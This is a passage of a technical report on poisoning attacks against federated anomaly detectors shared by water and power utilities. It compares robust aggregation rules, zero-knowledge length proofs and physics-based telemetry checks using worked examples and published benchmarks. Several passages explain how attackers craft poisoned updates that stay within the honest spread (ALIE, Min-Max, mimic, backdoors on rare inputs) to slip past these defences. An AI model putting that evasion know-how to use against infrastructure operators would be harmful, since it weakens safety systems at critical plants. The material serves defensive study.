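For electricity, the smart-meter simulations by Hossain and colleagues come closest to estimating the damage a compromised operator can do, but their main results are about how often a coordinator notices poisoning. They provide less information about what a bad forecast would cost a supplier, and there seems to be little direct evidence on that.

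A simple calculation shows how such an attack could work. A forecasting model that minimises squared error predicts roughly the average outcome for each set of conditions. Suppose that demand on heatwave evenings is 130% of normal, and that ten electricity suppliers hold equal numbers of heatwave records. One compromised supplier changes its records to show 100%. The shared forecast becomes

(9 × 130 + 100) / 10 = 127% of normal

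which is too low by three points. If only two of the suppliers have experienced heatwaves and one of them is compromised, it becomes

(130 + 100) / 2 = 115%

The forecast is now 15 points too low on the evenings when the grid has the least power to spare. If there are ten such evenings a year, the average daily error rises by at most 15 × 10 / 365, or about 0.4 points. The yearly average therefore hides the damage, as a detector's overall recall does. Suppliers should report the error separately for heatwaves, cold spells and other conditions when a mistake would be expensive.

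### Are the attackers in these studies realistic?

Several early papers argued that a single malicious client could stop a model from learning under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues recount one attack in which a lone client made the shared model misclassify a chosen input every time, and another that planted a backdoor in a word-prediction model with more than 90% success.

Shejwalkar and colleagues replied that such studies assume far too many attackers, often up to 25% of clients. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, because model poisoning requires breaking into each device and keeping control of it. They found that untargeted attacks at those levels did limited damage under plain averaging and almost none when the coordinator used simple defences such as a limit on the length of each update.

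Random selection explains much of this resilience. In one of the paper's simulations, the server picks 50 of 34,000 clients in each round. If 0.01% of the clients are compromised, or three or four in total, the server picks one of them only about once every 200 rounds.

The results for plain averaging need some caution. For handwritten characters, the paper's introduction reports that data poisoning lowered accuracy by two points and model poisoning by ten, while its results section gives about five and two, respectively. The study also scores each attack by the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that reached 80% and then collapsed would still score 80%. This measure is fair only if the coordinator keeps old versions and notices the collapse. The paper also states that, under plain averaging, selecting a single model poisoner prevents any further learning.

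More recent simulations by Chen and colleagues support part of the reply. They used 100 clients, selected ten at random in each round and made between 1% and 10% of the clients malicious. Many backdoors were weaker or less stable than in idealised tests, and one damaged ordinary accuracy so badly that people would have noticed. But a backdoor based on rare inputs was consistently effective on Texas100, a set of hospital records, and several attacks still worked on text and images.

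The central argument does not apply to a federation of ten utilities, where a single compromised member is 10% of the membership and takes part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues separately simulated a federation of 50 organisations whose customers supplied some poisoned data, and found no effect on accuracy even with plain averaging. Each organisation had 2% of the weight, whereas one of ten utilities would have 10%. The test also covered only untargeted attacks. They note elsewhere that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with advanced defences.

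They did not test model poisoning by organisations, because they consider it impractical. Banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside the network throughout training. This is a reasonable case for ruling out casual sabotage by a member, which would risk its reputation and a lawsuit. It is a weaker case for ruling out attacks by the state-aligned groups described earlier. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed that an intruder can stay hidden inside a well-guarded plant.

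Controlling several organisations at once is harder. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) regards collusion between organisations as unrealistic, since an attacker would have to breach several secure networks and coordinate without being noticed. In its experiments, however, malicious clients that never communicated with one another got past eight defences, which suggests that coordination may be unnecessary. The paper concludes that federated learning is much less secure than people believed. The attack was untargeted and the data were standard benchmarks, so the result does not show how well a plant detector would hold up. But it makes a compromised software supplier more worrying, because the copies of an attack at different utilities would not need to communicate.

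*PPFPL* (2025), which also concerns federations of organisations, assumes that up to half of the members may be malicious. Assumptions in the literature range from no model poisoning to nearly five malicious utilities in ten, and none is based on a count of real attacks. One compromised member, as recommended earlier, remains a sensible minimum for ten utilities to plan for. Two or more become plausible if members share a contractor, supplier or parent company.

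### Putting a cost on an attack that nobody has seen

There appears to be no publicly documented case of poisoning in a working federation, but this is weak evidence of safety. Few federations of infrastructure operators exist, and a targeted attack would be hard to recognise. Even after the detector missed an intrusion, the failure would look like an ordinary mistake.

Without real cases, an operator can extend the earlier cost example by asking how likely poisoning would have to be to cancel the gain from joining. The utility in that example gained 30 points in detection and had $150,000 a year left after paying to take part. Suppose that its new detector catches 80% of attacks, that each catch saves $5 million, and that someone who poisons the federation has a one in five chance of going on to attack this utility. Each successful poisoning then has an expected cost of

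0.2 × 0.8 × $5 million = $800,000

The gain disappears if the yearly chance of a successful poisoning through any of the other nine members reaches $150,000 / $800,000, or about 19%. If the risk is equal and independent across members, that is about 2.3% per member per year. The real threshold is lower because this calculation omits the cost of leaked information. The utility's security staff can judge whether the risk at its least protected partner is below that threshold, and a local detector running alongside the shared one would reduce the loss if they are wrong.

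## Choosing a rule for combining updates

Under plain averaging, a compromised operator can move the shared model as far as it likes. The coordinator can prevent this by changing the *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines the updates, to one that limits the effect of a few bad updates. Research papers call such rules "Byzantine-robust". They work best when honest operators send similar updates, but operators with different plants often send different ones.

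### Six utilities and one parameter

Suppose six utilities with equal weights each return a value for one parameter. Five are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which average 1.2. The sixth is compromised and sends 10, which raises the plain mean to 16 / 6 = 2.67.

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately. It sorts the values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of values. Here that is (1.2 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.25.

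The *trimmed mean* also sorts the values for each parameter. It drops the q highest and the q lowest and averages the rest. With q = 1, the result is

(1.1 + 1.2 + 1.3 + 1.4) / 4 = 1.25

*Krum* compares whole updates. With n operators, f of them assumed to be bad, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, each score uses three neighbours. The value 1.2 scores 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06, while 10 scores about 227. The values 1.1 and 1.3 also score 0.06, so any of the three could win. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates.

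*Length clipping* caps each update at length C before averaging. With C = 1.5, the 10 becomes 1.5 and the mean is 1.25. *Centred clipping* instead limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's combined update. If the previous combined update was 1.2 and the limit is 0.5, the 10 becomes 1.7 and the mean is 1.28.

Now suppose the plants differ more. The honest values are 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2, which still average 1.2, and the attacker sends 2.2, the same as the highest honest value.

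| Rule | Similar plants, bad value 10 | Different plants, bad value 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.67 | 1.37 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Trimmed mean, q = 1 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 | 0.9 or 1.5 |
| Length clipping, C = 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Centred clipping, limit 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

With different plants, the median barely improves on the plain mean, and the trimmed mean is worse. It drops the honest 0.2 and only one of the two values of 2.2, so the attack pulls the result up. Krum does not select 1.2, exactly the honest average. Length clipping does well here because the bad value exceeds the length limit. If the attacker instead sends −1.5, which is within the limit, the clipped mean falls to 0.63, while the median is 1.05. Centred clipping has an advantage in this example because it starts from the right answer.

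### Using a trusted dataset or a record of past rounds

*FLTrust* requires the coordinator to have a small dataset that it knows is clean. The coordinator trains on this data to produce a reference update, then gives each operator the trust score

score = max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the operator's update and the reference. It scales every update to the length of the reference and averages them using the scores as weights.

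Suppose the reference is (1, 0), two honest utilities send (4, 3) and (0.6, −0.8), and an attacker sends (−10, 0). The scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Scaling turns (4, 3) into (0.8, 0.6), so the result is

[0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8)] / 1.4 = (0.71, 0)

The attacker has no effect, and adding more like it would not change the result. However, the coordinator needs data that represent every member. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as often impractical, because the coordinator seldom knows how the members' data are distributed, and holding such data could breach their privacy. A utility with unusual equipment could send an honest update at right angles to the reference and score zero.

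*FoolsGold* assumes that attackers behave alike, so it adds up each operator's updates over all rounds and reduces the weight of operators whose totals point in similar directions. In simplified form, an operator's weight is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any other operator. Two hijacked utilities with a similarity of 0.95 would each get a weight of 0.05, and an honest one whose highest similarity is 0.3 would get 0.7. FoolsGold does not catch a lone attacker, because no other operator's updates resemble the attacker's. It could also wrongly reduce the weight of two honest plants of the same design if their updates are similar.

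The next table shows how many bad operators each rule can tolerate in principle in a group of ten, based on the conditions that Zhang and colleagues list.

| Rule | What it assumes | Most bad operators in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Honest values lie close together | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | The same, and q is at least the number of bad operators | 4 |
| Krum | Honest updates lie closest to one another, and f is known | 3 |
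| Length clipping | Bad updates do harm mainly through their size | 4, which can together shift the mean by 0.4C per round |
| FLTrust | The coordinator's data are clean and representative | No fixed limit |
| FoolsGold | Honest updates differ and bad ones are alike | 4, but a lone attacker escapes |

These are the points at which the mathematical guarantees fail, not safe levels. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) notes that no guarantee is possible in general once half the operators are bad. FLTrust can exceed this limit only because it uses outside information. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum and the trimmed mean also need the number of attackers in advance, which nobody can tell the coordinator.

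### Why different plants put a floor under the error

Suppose nine of ten utilities return 0 for a parameter and the tenth returns 10. If the tenth is compromised, the right answer is 0. If it is honest and runs an unusual plant, the right answer is the average of all ten, which is 1. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same result, which is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

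Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let δ be the largest share of operators that may be bad, and let ζ² be the limit on the average squared distance between an honest operator's gradient and the mean honest gradient. For any training method, there are cases in which

squared error ≥ constant × δ × ζ²

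The error here is the length of the mean honest gradient at the final parameters, which is zero at the best model. In the example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is (9 × 1² + 9²) / 10 = 9, so δζ² is 0.9. The unavoidable squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

The theorem holds even for smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, which are the easiest to minimise, and more rounds of training do not help. But it describes the worst case. No rule can guarantee a better result for every federation whose honest updates are this spread out, although some federations may get one.

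The formula also implies that halving the spread lowers the floor as much as growing from 10 members to 40, if one member is compromised in each case. Operators can sometimes reduce the spread by preparing their data differently. In the earlier example of two water tanks, the plants learned different values only because the tanks' floor areas differ. If each plant divides its net inflow by its tank's area before training, both learn the value 5 and their honest updates agree.

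A sufficiently flexible model can also avoid the limit. If one set of parameters fits every honest operator's data perfectly, the honest gradients all shrink to zero there, so an attacker has less and less spread to hide in as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model despite the attackers, but under a strict condition. The average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean must stay below 1 / (60cδ) times the squared length of that mean, where c depends on the aggregation rule. If c were 1 and one operator in ten were bad (δ = 0.1), that distance would have to stay below one-sixth of the squared length. A small detector for very different plants may be far from meeting this condition.

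Allouah and colleagues calculated how close each rule comes to the best possible result by bounding its squared error by a coefficient times the variance of the honest updates. Leaving out constant factors, the coefficient when one of ten operators is bad is 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.13 for Krum and 1.27 for the median. When three are bad, the coefficients are 1.31, 1.75 and 3.06. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee, but the tests below show that this does not make it the best rule in practice.

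### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

An attacker who knows how these rules work will not send 10. The attack called "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) calculates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter and sends

mean ± z × standard deviation

with z small enough for the result to look ordinary. In the example of different plants, the standard deviation is 0.66, so z = 1.5 gives 1.2 + 1.5 × 0.66 = 2.2, exactly the bad value used there. Among the similar plants, the same attack could send only 1.41. The trimmed mean would then be wrong by 0.05 instead of 0.25. Each push is small, but the attacker can repeat it in the same direction every round.

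Other attacks exploit particular weaknesses. Min-Max sends an update as far from the honest average as possible, while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. "Fall of Empires" sends a reversed copy of the honest average. If the copy is small, it can pass a distance check and still push the model backwards. *FoggyTrust* (2026) describes attacks that search for the most harmful update a known rule will let through. Versions designed for Krum and the trimmed mean severely reduced the accuracy of models trained with those rules.

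Karimireddy and colleagues introduced the mimic attack, in which attackers copy one honest operator's update, giving that operator's data extra weight. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content. In a test on handwritten digits with five attackers among 25 participants and uneven data, accuracy was 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, but 93% with plain averaging.

In benchmarks, researchers usually let the attacker see every honest update, which is more than a compromised utility would normally know. But the utility can work out the combined update from the change in the shared model, and can use its own data to estimate roughly how much the honest updates vary. The benchmark results are therefore pessimistic, but not by enough to dismiss them.

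### How the rules perform in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits when each client sent one gradient per round. The accuracy columns give averages over attacks that aim to ruin the model, and the last two columns give the average success rate of targeted attacks such as backdoors.

| Rule | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data | Targeted success, even data | Targeted success, uneven data |
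|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71% | 47% | 78% | 63% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 21% | 39% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% | 12% | 39% |
| Length clipping | 83% | 62% | 78% | 65% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 20% | 20% |
| FoolsGold | 85% | 81% | 58% | 22% |

On uneven data, the trimmed mean and Krum were less accurate than plain averaging. Length clipping did not stop targeted attacks, which are the greater danger to a plant. FLTrust did well throughout, but it used clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real coordinator might not have. FoolsGold's 81% fell to 42% when clients trained for several local steps. The benchmark's overall conclusion is that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data.

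Averages over many attacks understate the risk, because a real attacker would pick the one that works best. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) reports each attack separately for a federation of ten clients, three of them malicious. The clients classified photographs into ten categories, so guessing scores 10%. They trained for ten local steps per round and used momentum, which smooths updates over time. The hidden attack is ALIE, and the crude one reverses an update and greatly enlarges it.

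| Rule | Even data, worst attack | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, hidden attack | Uneven data, crude attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10% | 70% | 24% | 10% |
| Median | 81% | 77% | 16% | 67% |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 77% | 11% | 68% |
| Krum | 80% | 70% | 19% | 63% |
| Centred clipping | 38% | 77% | 25% | 37% |
| ProDiGy | 80% | 66% | 57% | 66% |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum handled every attack on even data and the crude attack on uneven data. Against the hidden attack on uneven data, all three did worse than no defence. However, these tests were severe, with three attackers in ten. With two in ten and a slightly shorter run, the trimmed mean reached 42% against the hidden attack. With two in 20, equivalent to one compromised utility in ten, the standard rules reached 50–54%.

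ProDiGy, the team's own rule, favours updates that lie near the others but marks down clusters of updates that are suspiciously alike. It was the best defence against the hidden attack, but it lowered accuracy when nobody attacked and did worse than plain averaging (47% versus 64%) against attackers that reversed the signs of their updates. It also has a flaw that matters to small federations, because the formula measures variation within groups of f updates. If the coordinator assumes a single attacker, each group contains one update, so the variation is zero and every operator gets a score of zero.

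In this test, the standard rules were applied after *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. Allouah and colleagues, who proposed this step, found that it raised the median's accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 19% to 75%. Several differences probably explain why the table shows only 16%. They used handwritten digits, which are easier to classify than photographs, and had four attackers among 17 clients instead of three among ten. They also scored each run by its best accuracy at any point, which hides any later collapse.

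Researchers also disagree about centred clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommend it because it stayed close to ideal accuracy in their experiments. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), citing two later studies, reports that its performance can deteriorate substantially under poisoning with uneven data. The clipping limit probably explains part of the difference in results. The right limit depends on the spread of honest updates, which changes during training, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe setting the limit automatically as an open problem. Ergisi and colleagues used a fixed limit of 10, and a large bad update can do a lot of harm if the limit is too loose.

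These tests all used images. Nijsse and colleagues compared seven rules on a water testbed, which is closer to a real plant. Their comparison also included checks on the updates.

### Honest operators that look like attackers

A robust rule can damage a model even when nobody is attacking. Suppose ten utilities train a shared detector, and only one of them treats seawater. For a parameter that matters only for desalination, that utility returns 10 and the other nine return 0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0, so the detector never learns from the seawater utility's data.

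Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 honest participants and a set of digits in which some were much rarer than others. When the data was divided unevenly among the participants, plain averaging and centred clipping both reached about 99% accuracy, Krum 90% and the median 80%. Models trained with Krum or the median learned mainly the common digits. When the researchers shuffled the data among the participants, every rule reached about 98% or more.

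For utilities, the rare data may be the most valuable. If only one member has suffered a pump attack, its update will differ from the others' because it reflects the kind of attack they joined to learn about. A rule that drops the update protects the other members from a possible attacker but also keeps them from learning to defend against pump attacks. The excluded member still spends resources on taking part and still exposes its updates, so it may do better on its own.

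*Bucketing*, which averages updates in small random groups before applying the rule, gives unusual operators more influence. With groups of two, it raised the median's accuracy in the same test from 80% to 96%. But one bad update corrupts its whole group's average, so if ten utilities are grouped in pairs, a single attacker affects a fifth of the rule's inputs instead of a tenth.

Fang and colleagues propose the opposite remedy. In each round, the coordinator finds the update furthest from the extremes and adds copies of it before taking the median or trimmed mean. In the example of different plants, that update is 1.2, and three extra copies bring the median from 1.35 to 1.2. They report better results than existing rules on six datasets and against 12 attacks. In a federation of ten, however, the copies would count the most typical plant's update several times and further reduce the desalination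 plant's influence.

Before agreeing to a rule, the members can measure how much it worsens each member's results when there are no attackers. They train once with plain averaging and once with the proposed rule, then compare the results for each member separately. If one member's targeted recall drops sharply under the rule, the rule is treating that member as an attacker.

### Which rule to start with

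The choice depends first on whether the coordinator can see individual updates. Every rule here except length clipping and centred clipping needs that access, which ordinary secure aggregation blocks. Operators can apply either kind of clipping themselves, because they all know the previous round's combined update.

| Federation | Starting rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation hides the updates | Equal weights and either length or centred clipping, which each operator applies before masking | Little protection against backdoors, and the coordinator cannot see whether an operator really clipped |
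| Similar plants, visible updates | Length clipping followed by the median | Attacks that stay within the remaining spread |
| Different plants, with at least five of each type | A separate model for each type, using the median | One attacker is a larger share of a smaller group |
| Different plants, with too few of each type | Centred clipping, with a limit based on the spread in a clean trial | Hidden attacks still work |
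| The coordinator has clean records from every type of plant | FLTrust | Any gap or error in those records |

The median is a better default than the trimmed mean because it did better in Zhang and colleagues' tests and does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. Krum is a poor choice for ten utilities, since it discards nine of the ten updates each round. FoolsGold's comparison of updates is more useful for flagging members that may share a contractor or parent company than as the main rule.

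If a federation uses the trimmed mean, it should set q to the number of compromised members in its threat model. A lower value lets bad updates through, and a higher value discards more data. With ten members, for example, q = 3 discards six of every ten values. *ByzFL* (2025) is a software framework for testing robust rules. It includes nearest-neighbour mixing, bucketing and two kinds of clipping, so members can compare them on their own data.

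Several signs suggest that a rule is failing:

- The rule discards most of the same operator's values round after round.
- The combined update keeps differing from the plain average in the same direction.
- Two supposedly independent operators send nearly identical updates.
- Targeted recall falls at one member while the average score holds steady.
- Leaving out one operator, or changing q or f by one, produces a noticeably different detector.

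Secure aggregation hides the individual updates needed to check the first three signs, but members can still check the fourth by testing the shared model on their own data. New equipment at a plant can produce the first two signs without any attack, and two plants of the same design can produce the third, so the coordinator should ask a plant's operator what has changed before excluding the plant.

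## Checking updates and training data without seeing them

Secure aggregation hides each operator's update from the coordinator, but most robust rules need to compare individual updates. In the earlier masking example, operator A's update of 12 reached the coordinator as 69. A harmful update of 90 with the same masks would have arrived as 47, and neither number would have looked suspicious. A compromised operator can also skip clipping its update, or make the total meaningless by using masks that don't match its partners'.

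### What privacy and robustness cost together

A federation can hide its data with noise instead of masks. Each operator adds noise to its own update, and the coordinator applies a robust rule to the noisy updates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a limit on how accurate such a federation can be. Suppose that n operators have m records each, that up to f operators are compromised, and that the model has d parameters. Leaving out logarithmic factors, there are cases in which

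error ≥ constant × [d / (ε² × n × m²) + f / (ε² × n × m²) + (f / n) × G²]

The error is how far the honest operators' average loss is above its minimum. The privacy setting for a single record is ε, and G² is an upper bound on how much the honest operators' gradients differ, like ζ² in the earlier theorem on uneven data.

The term with d is the error that privacy adds when nobody attacks, and the term with G² is the error that robustness adds without privacy. The remaining term, f / (ε² × n × m²), is the extra error from having both. It is smaller than the privacy term by a factor of d / f, so it is negligible with a million parameters and one compromised operator.

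That holds only if the coordinator uses a good enough rule. Allouah and colleagues designed one that tries every way of leaving out f updates, measures each remaining group's spread in the direction where its updates differ most, and averages the group with the smallest spread. With ten utilities and one attacker, there are only ten groups to compare. If the coordinator uses the median instead, the guarantee's term for having both privacy and robustness gains an extra factor of d, which makes it f times as large as the privacy term. One attacker could then roughly double the guaranteed limit on the error from noise, and three could quadruple it.

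The theorem assumes an honest-but-curious coordinator, fewer than half of the operators compromised, and privacy protection for single records only. The proof uses a very simple task, estimating an average. For ten utilities with 10,000 records each, it requires ε to be at most about 0.018, far below the published values of 2 to 20 mentioned earlier. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker limit. Their method matches the limit for smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, which neural networks generally do not have.

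The theorem does not cover secure aggregation, but the formula suggests how much masking could reduce the error from noise. If one party held all n × m records, the privacy term would be d / (ε² × n² × m²), which is a tenth as large for ten utilities. Utilities can get close to that by masking their updates and splitting the noise among themselves, but the coordinator then sees only the total. Ten utilities must therefore either accept about ten times as much squared error from noise or find a way to check updates that the coordinator cannot read.

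### Proving that a hidden update is short

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Such proofs often start with a commitment, a number that fixes a value but keeps it hidden. To commit to a value v, an operator picks a random r and publishes g^v × h^r, where g and h are public numbers.

In a toy example modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3, committing to 3 with r = 4 gives 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which reduces to 4. Committing to 5 with r = 2 gives 2⁵ × 3² = 288, which reduces to 12. Multiplying the two commitments gives 48, which reduces to 2. This is also the commitment to 3 + 5 = 8 with r = 4 + 2 = 6, so the coordinator can add up values it cannot see.

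*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) used commitments to enforce a limit on the length of updates under secure aggregation. An operator commits to each entry of its update and to that entry's square, and proves that the squares are correct. Multiplying the commitments to the squares gives a commitment to the squared length, which the operator proves is below the limit. The operator must also prove that each entry is small, because the arithmetic is modular and a large square can wrap around. Modulo 100, for example, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0, so a long update could pass as one of length zero.

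Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, rely on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the limit is 5 and the update is (2, 3). The squared limit exceeds the squared length by

25 − 13 = 12 = 3² + 1² + 1² + 1²

For the update (3, 6), the difference is 25 − 45 = −20, and no four squares add up to a negative number. An operator that proves it knows four numbers whose squares add up to the difference has therefore proved that its update is within the limit.

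These proofs are practical for small models. With RoFL, proving a limit on each of 8,192 entries took 5.5 seconds on a 16-processor cloud machine, and the update and proof came to about 1.6 megabytes. The coordinator checked the proof in 0.57 seconds. With Armadillo, an operator needed 15 seconds on an Apple M4 processor for about 16,000 parameters and sent 660 kilobytes. Ma and colleagues did not test Armadillo on larger models. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 100,000 would take about a minute and a half and a million about 15 minutes, which could be acceptable for overnight training.

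When the limit applies to single entries, the coordinator can save time by checking a random sample, picked after the operator has committed. If 100 of 100,000 entries are too large and the coordinator checks 5,000, the chance of missing them all is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%, but it would miss a single oversized entry 95% of the time.

The systems also differ in how they handle cheating clients. RoFL discards an update whose proof fails, but if the masks do not cancel, the coordinator abandons the round and continues with a different group of clients. A federation of only ten utilities has no other group to use, so one intruder could keep blocking its training. One version of a related system, ACORN, finds and removes cheating clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that this version usually needs up to 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 500 to 2,000 clients, compared with three for Armadillo.

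However, Armadillo's published settings do not suit a small federation. It splits the key to each update among a committee of 512 participants, and its formula requires more than 255 even if nobody cheats or drops out. Ten utilities could hold about 51 shares each, but somebody would have to adapt and test the software.

Buyers should also be careful about claims that these systems resist a malicious coordinator. Nijsse and colleagues describe Armadillo that way, but its security proof assumes a coordinator that follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues write that RoFL and one version of ACORN are presented as private against a malicious coordinator but have no formal proof that covers the length checks. They add that the usual proof technique fails once a protocol includes such checks.

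A proof can cover an update's direction as well as its length. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the coordinator trains a reference model on clean data, and each operator proves that its hidden model is close to the reference in both distance and angle. This method resembles FLTrust with hidden updates, and it also needs clean, representative data.

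### Why a short update can still do harm

Lycklama and colleagues tested the length limit against attackers who knew it and trained harmful updates short enough to pass. One compromised client took part in every round, among 30 clients in the test on handwritten digits and 40 in the test on photographs. The limit was 1.5 times the median length of the updates. Clients can report these lengths themselves, since the median tolerates false reports from a minority.

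The limit worked against attacks on common images but not against attacks on rare ones. Attempts to make the model mistake ordinary 7s for 1s, or green cars for birds, succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. The success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for European-style 7s and after 500 rounds for planes in one airline's colours. Honest clients keep correcting the model on common images but have few or no examples of the rare ones.

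When utilities train an autoencoder, attack readings are rare in this sense. Lycklama and colleagues think sustained attacks are unlikely in practice, but they assume that devices are selected at random from a large pool, which a federation of ten utilities does not do. A compromised utility in such a federation would also have three to four times the share that the attacker had in these tests.

### Checking the telemetry against physics

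A length limit cannot show whether an operator trained on real readings. Nijsse and colleagues propose checking the readings against *process invariants*, physical relations that hold in normal operation. They use mass balances and pump-flow relations.

A mass balance connects a tank's level with its flows:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

In the earlier example of a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres, a net inflow of 20 litres a second should raise the level by 5 millimetres in five seconds. If the telemetry shows a fall of 3 millimetres, it is off by 8 millimetres.

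A pump-flow relation requires a running pump to pass roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump to pass none. If a pump is off but the meter behind it shows water moving, at least one reading is wrong. The check skips moments when a pump is starting or stopping, and it treats valves the same way.

Software finds these relations in a record of attack-free operation. For each relation, it measures how far the attack-free readings deviate and sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of those deviations. If 99.9% of readings deviate by 2 millimetres or less, the tolerance is 3 millimetres. A row of telemetry fails if it deviates from any relation by more than the tolerance. The coordinator accepts an operator's update only if at most 1% of the rows in its training batch fail.

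The main experiment used recordings from the SWaT treatment testbed and was repeated with 20 random seeds. Ten simulated operators, three of them compromised, trained an autoencoder for 25 rounds. The attackers inserted recordings of real attacks on the testbed into a quarter of their rows and trained on them as normal operation. In a harder version, the attackers knew every invariant and tolerance and adjusted their false readings to pass the check.

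Across SWaT, WADI (a water-distribution testbed) and BATADAL (a simulated city network), the check accepted all 25 shards, or portions of data, from honest operators. At most 0.51% of the rows in any honest shard failed. Invented telemetry usually failed by a wide margin. Shifting the pump and valve states in time, by five minutes on SWaT, made between 28% and 97% of rows fail on average, depending on the site.

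The table shows the damage from replayed attacks on SWaT under seven aggregation rules, and how much of that damage the nine-invariant check prevented. The fourth column shows the effect of forcing attackers to adjust their data. The last column adds the effect of rejecting the batches that still failed the check.

| Rule | Poisoned updates the rule accepted | Targeted recall lost, in points | Loss avoided by adjustment alone | Loss avoided by the full check |
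|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 11.7 | 59% | 82% |
| Median | 100% | 6.2 | 50% | 68% |
| Length clipping | 100% | 8.2 | 75% | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 7.0 | 59% | 77% |
| FLTrust | 22% | 2.2 | 47% | 63% |
| FoolsGold | 66% | 10.6 | −14% | 5% |
| Krum | 0% | 8.4 | 0% | 29% |

For the first five rules together, the check restored 78% of the lost targeted recall (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%). It gave no reliable benefit with FoolsGold. Krum's loss came from adopting a single operator's update each round, not from poisoning, since it accepted no poisoned updates.

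The check does not replace a rule for combining updates, because an operator that trains on honest telemetry and then reverses or enlarges its update passes every time. With plain averaging, those attacks caused losses of 7.1 and 8.8 points. FLTrust kept the loss from each of the four kinds of tampering tested to 1.5 points or less, but it requires visible updates. Under secure aggregation, the check pairs naturally with a length limit with a proof. Length clipping also had the best result in the last column of the table, although Nijsse and colleagues did not test the check with masked updates.

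### How far to trust the result

The 78% is a share of a small loss. With plain averaging, targeted recall over all 20 runs averaged 19.8% without attackers, 13.3% with them, and 18.6% when the check was added. Even the unpoisoned detector therefore missed about four-fifths of the targeted attack rows. The losses in the table are larger because they exclude runs in which poisoning lowered recall by less than one point, including nine of the 20 runs with plain averaging.

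The ten operators were slices of one plant's record, each about six and a half hours long, so one set of invariants fitted them all, and the researchers could derive it from data they knew to be clean. Real plants would each need their own set. A compromised plant could derive its invariants from doctored records and end up with tolerances wide enough to let an attack through. An outside engineer could derive them before the plant joins the federation, but would have to repeat the work whenever the plant replaces a pump or recalibrates a meter.

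Even with zero rejections among 25 shards, the true rejection rate could also be as high as about 11%, and that upper limit is probably higher because shards from the same site resemble one another. The check is sensitive to the 1% threshold. At 0.5%, it rejected one honest shard, while at 2% it accepted nearly every batch that attackers had adjusted.

The number of invariants made a large difference. A set of five covered 12 of SWaT's 35 recorded attacks, and rejecting batches with that set gave no significant benefit beyond the effect of forcing attackers to adjust their data. A set of nine covered 20 attacks, but the team loosened the search settings to get it only after seeing that the set of five had missed a ten-hour attack. The main result therefore depends partly on knowledge of the test attacks, which a utility would not have about future attacks.

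Even with nine invariants, 63% of the adjusted batches passed. Adjusting the batches still weakened the attack, and this accounts for 55 of the 78 percentage points. To satisfy the invariants, attackers had to give some sensors strange values, including a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour. A rule against negative flows would have caught that batch, but an attacker who knew the rule could have worked around it.

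The check also accepts genuine readings in the wrong order. When the researchers cut normal operation into 12 blocks and shuffled them, at most 0.36% of the rows failed on average, because the readings within each block still obeyed physics. The check also accepts a replayed attack that breaks no invariant.

The check's coverage depends on what a plant measures. WADI had no usable mass balances because nobody metered consumer demand, and its seven pump and valve relations covered only three of 14 attacks. At HAI, a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three weak balances, and the check accepted every batch. A method designed for water plants may therefore not work on a power company's equipment.

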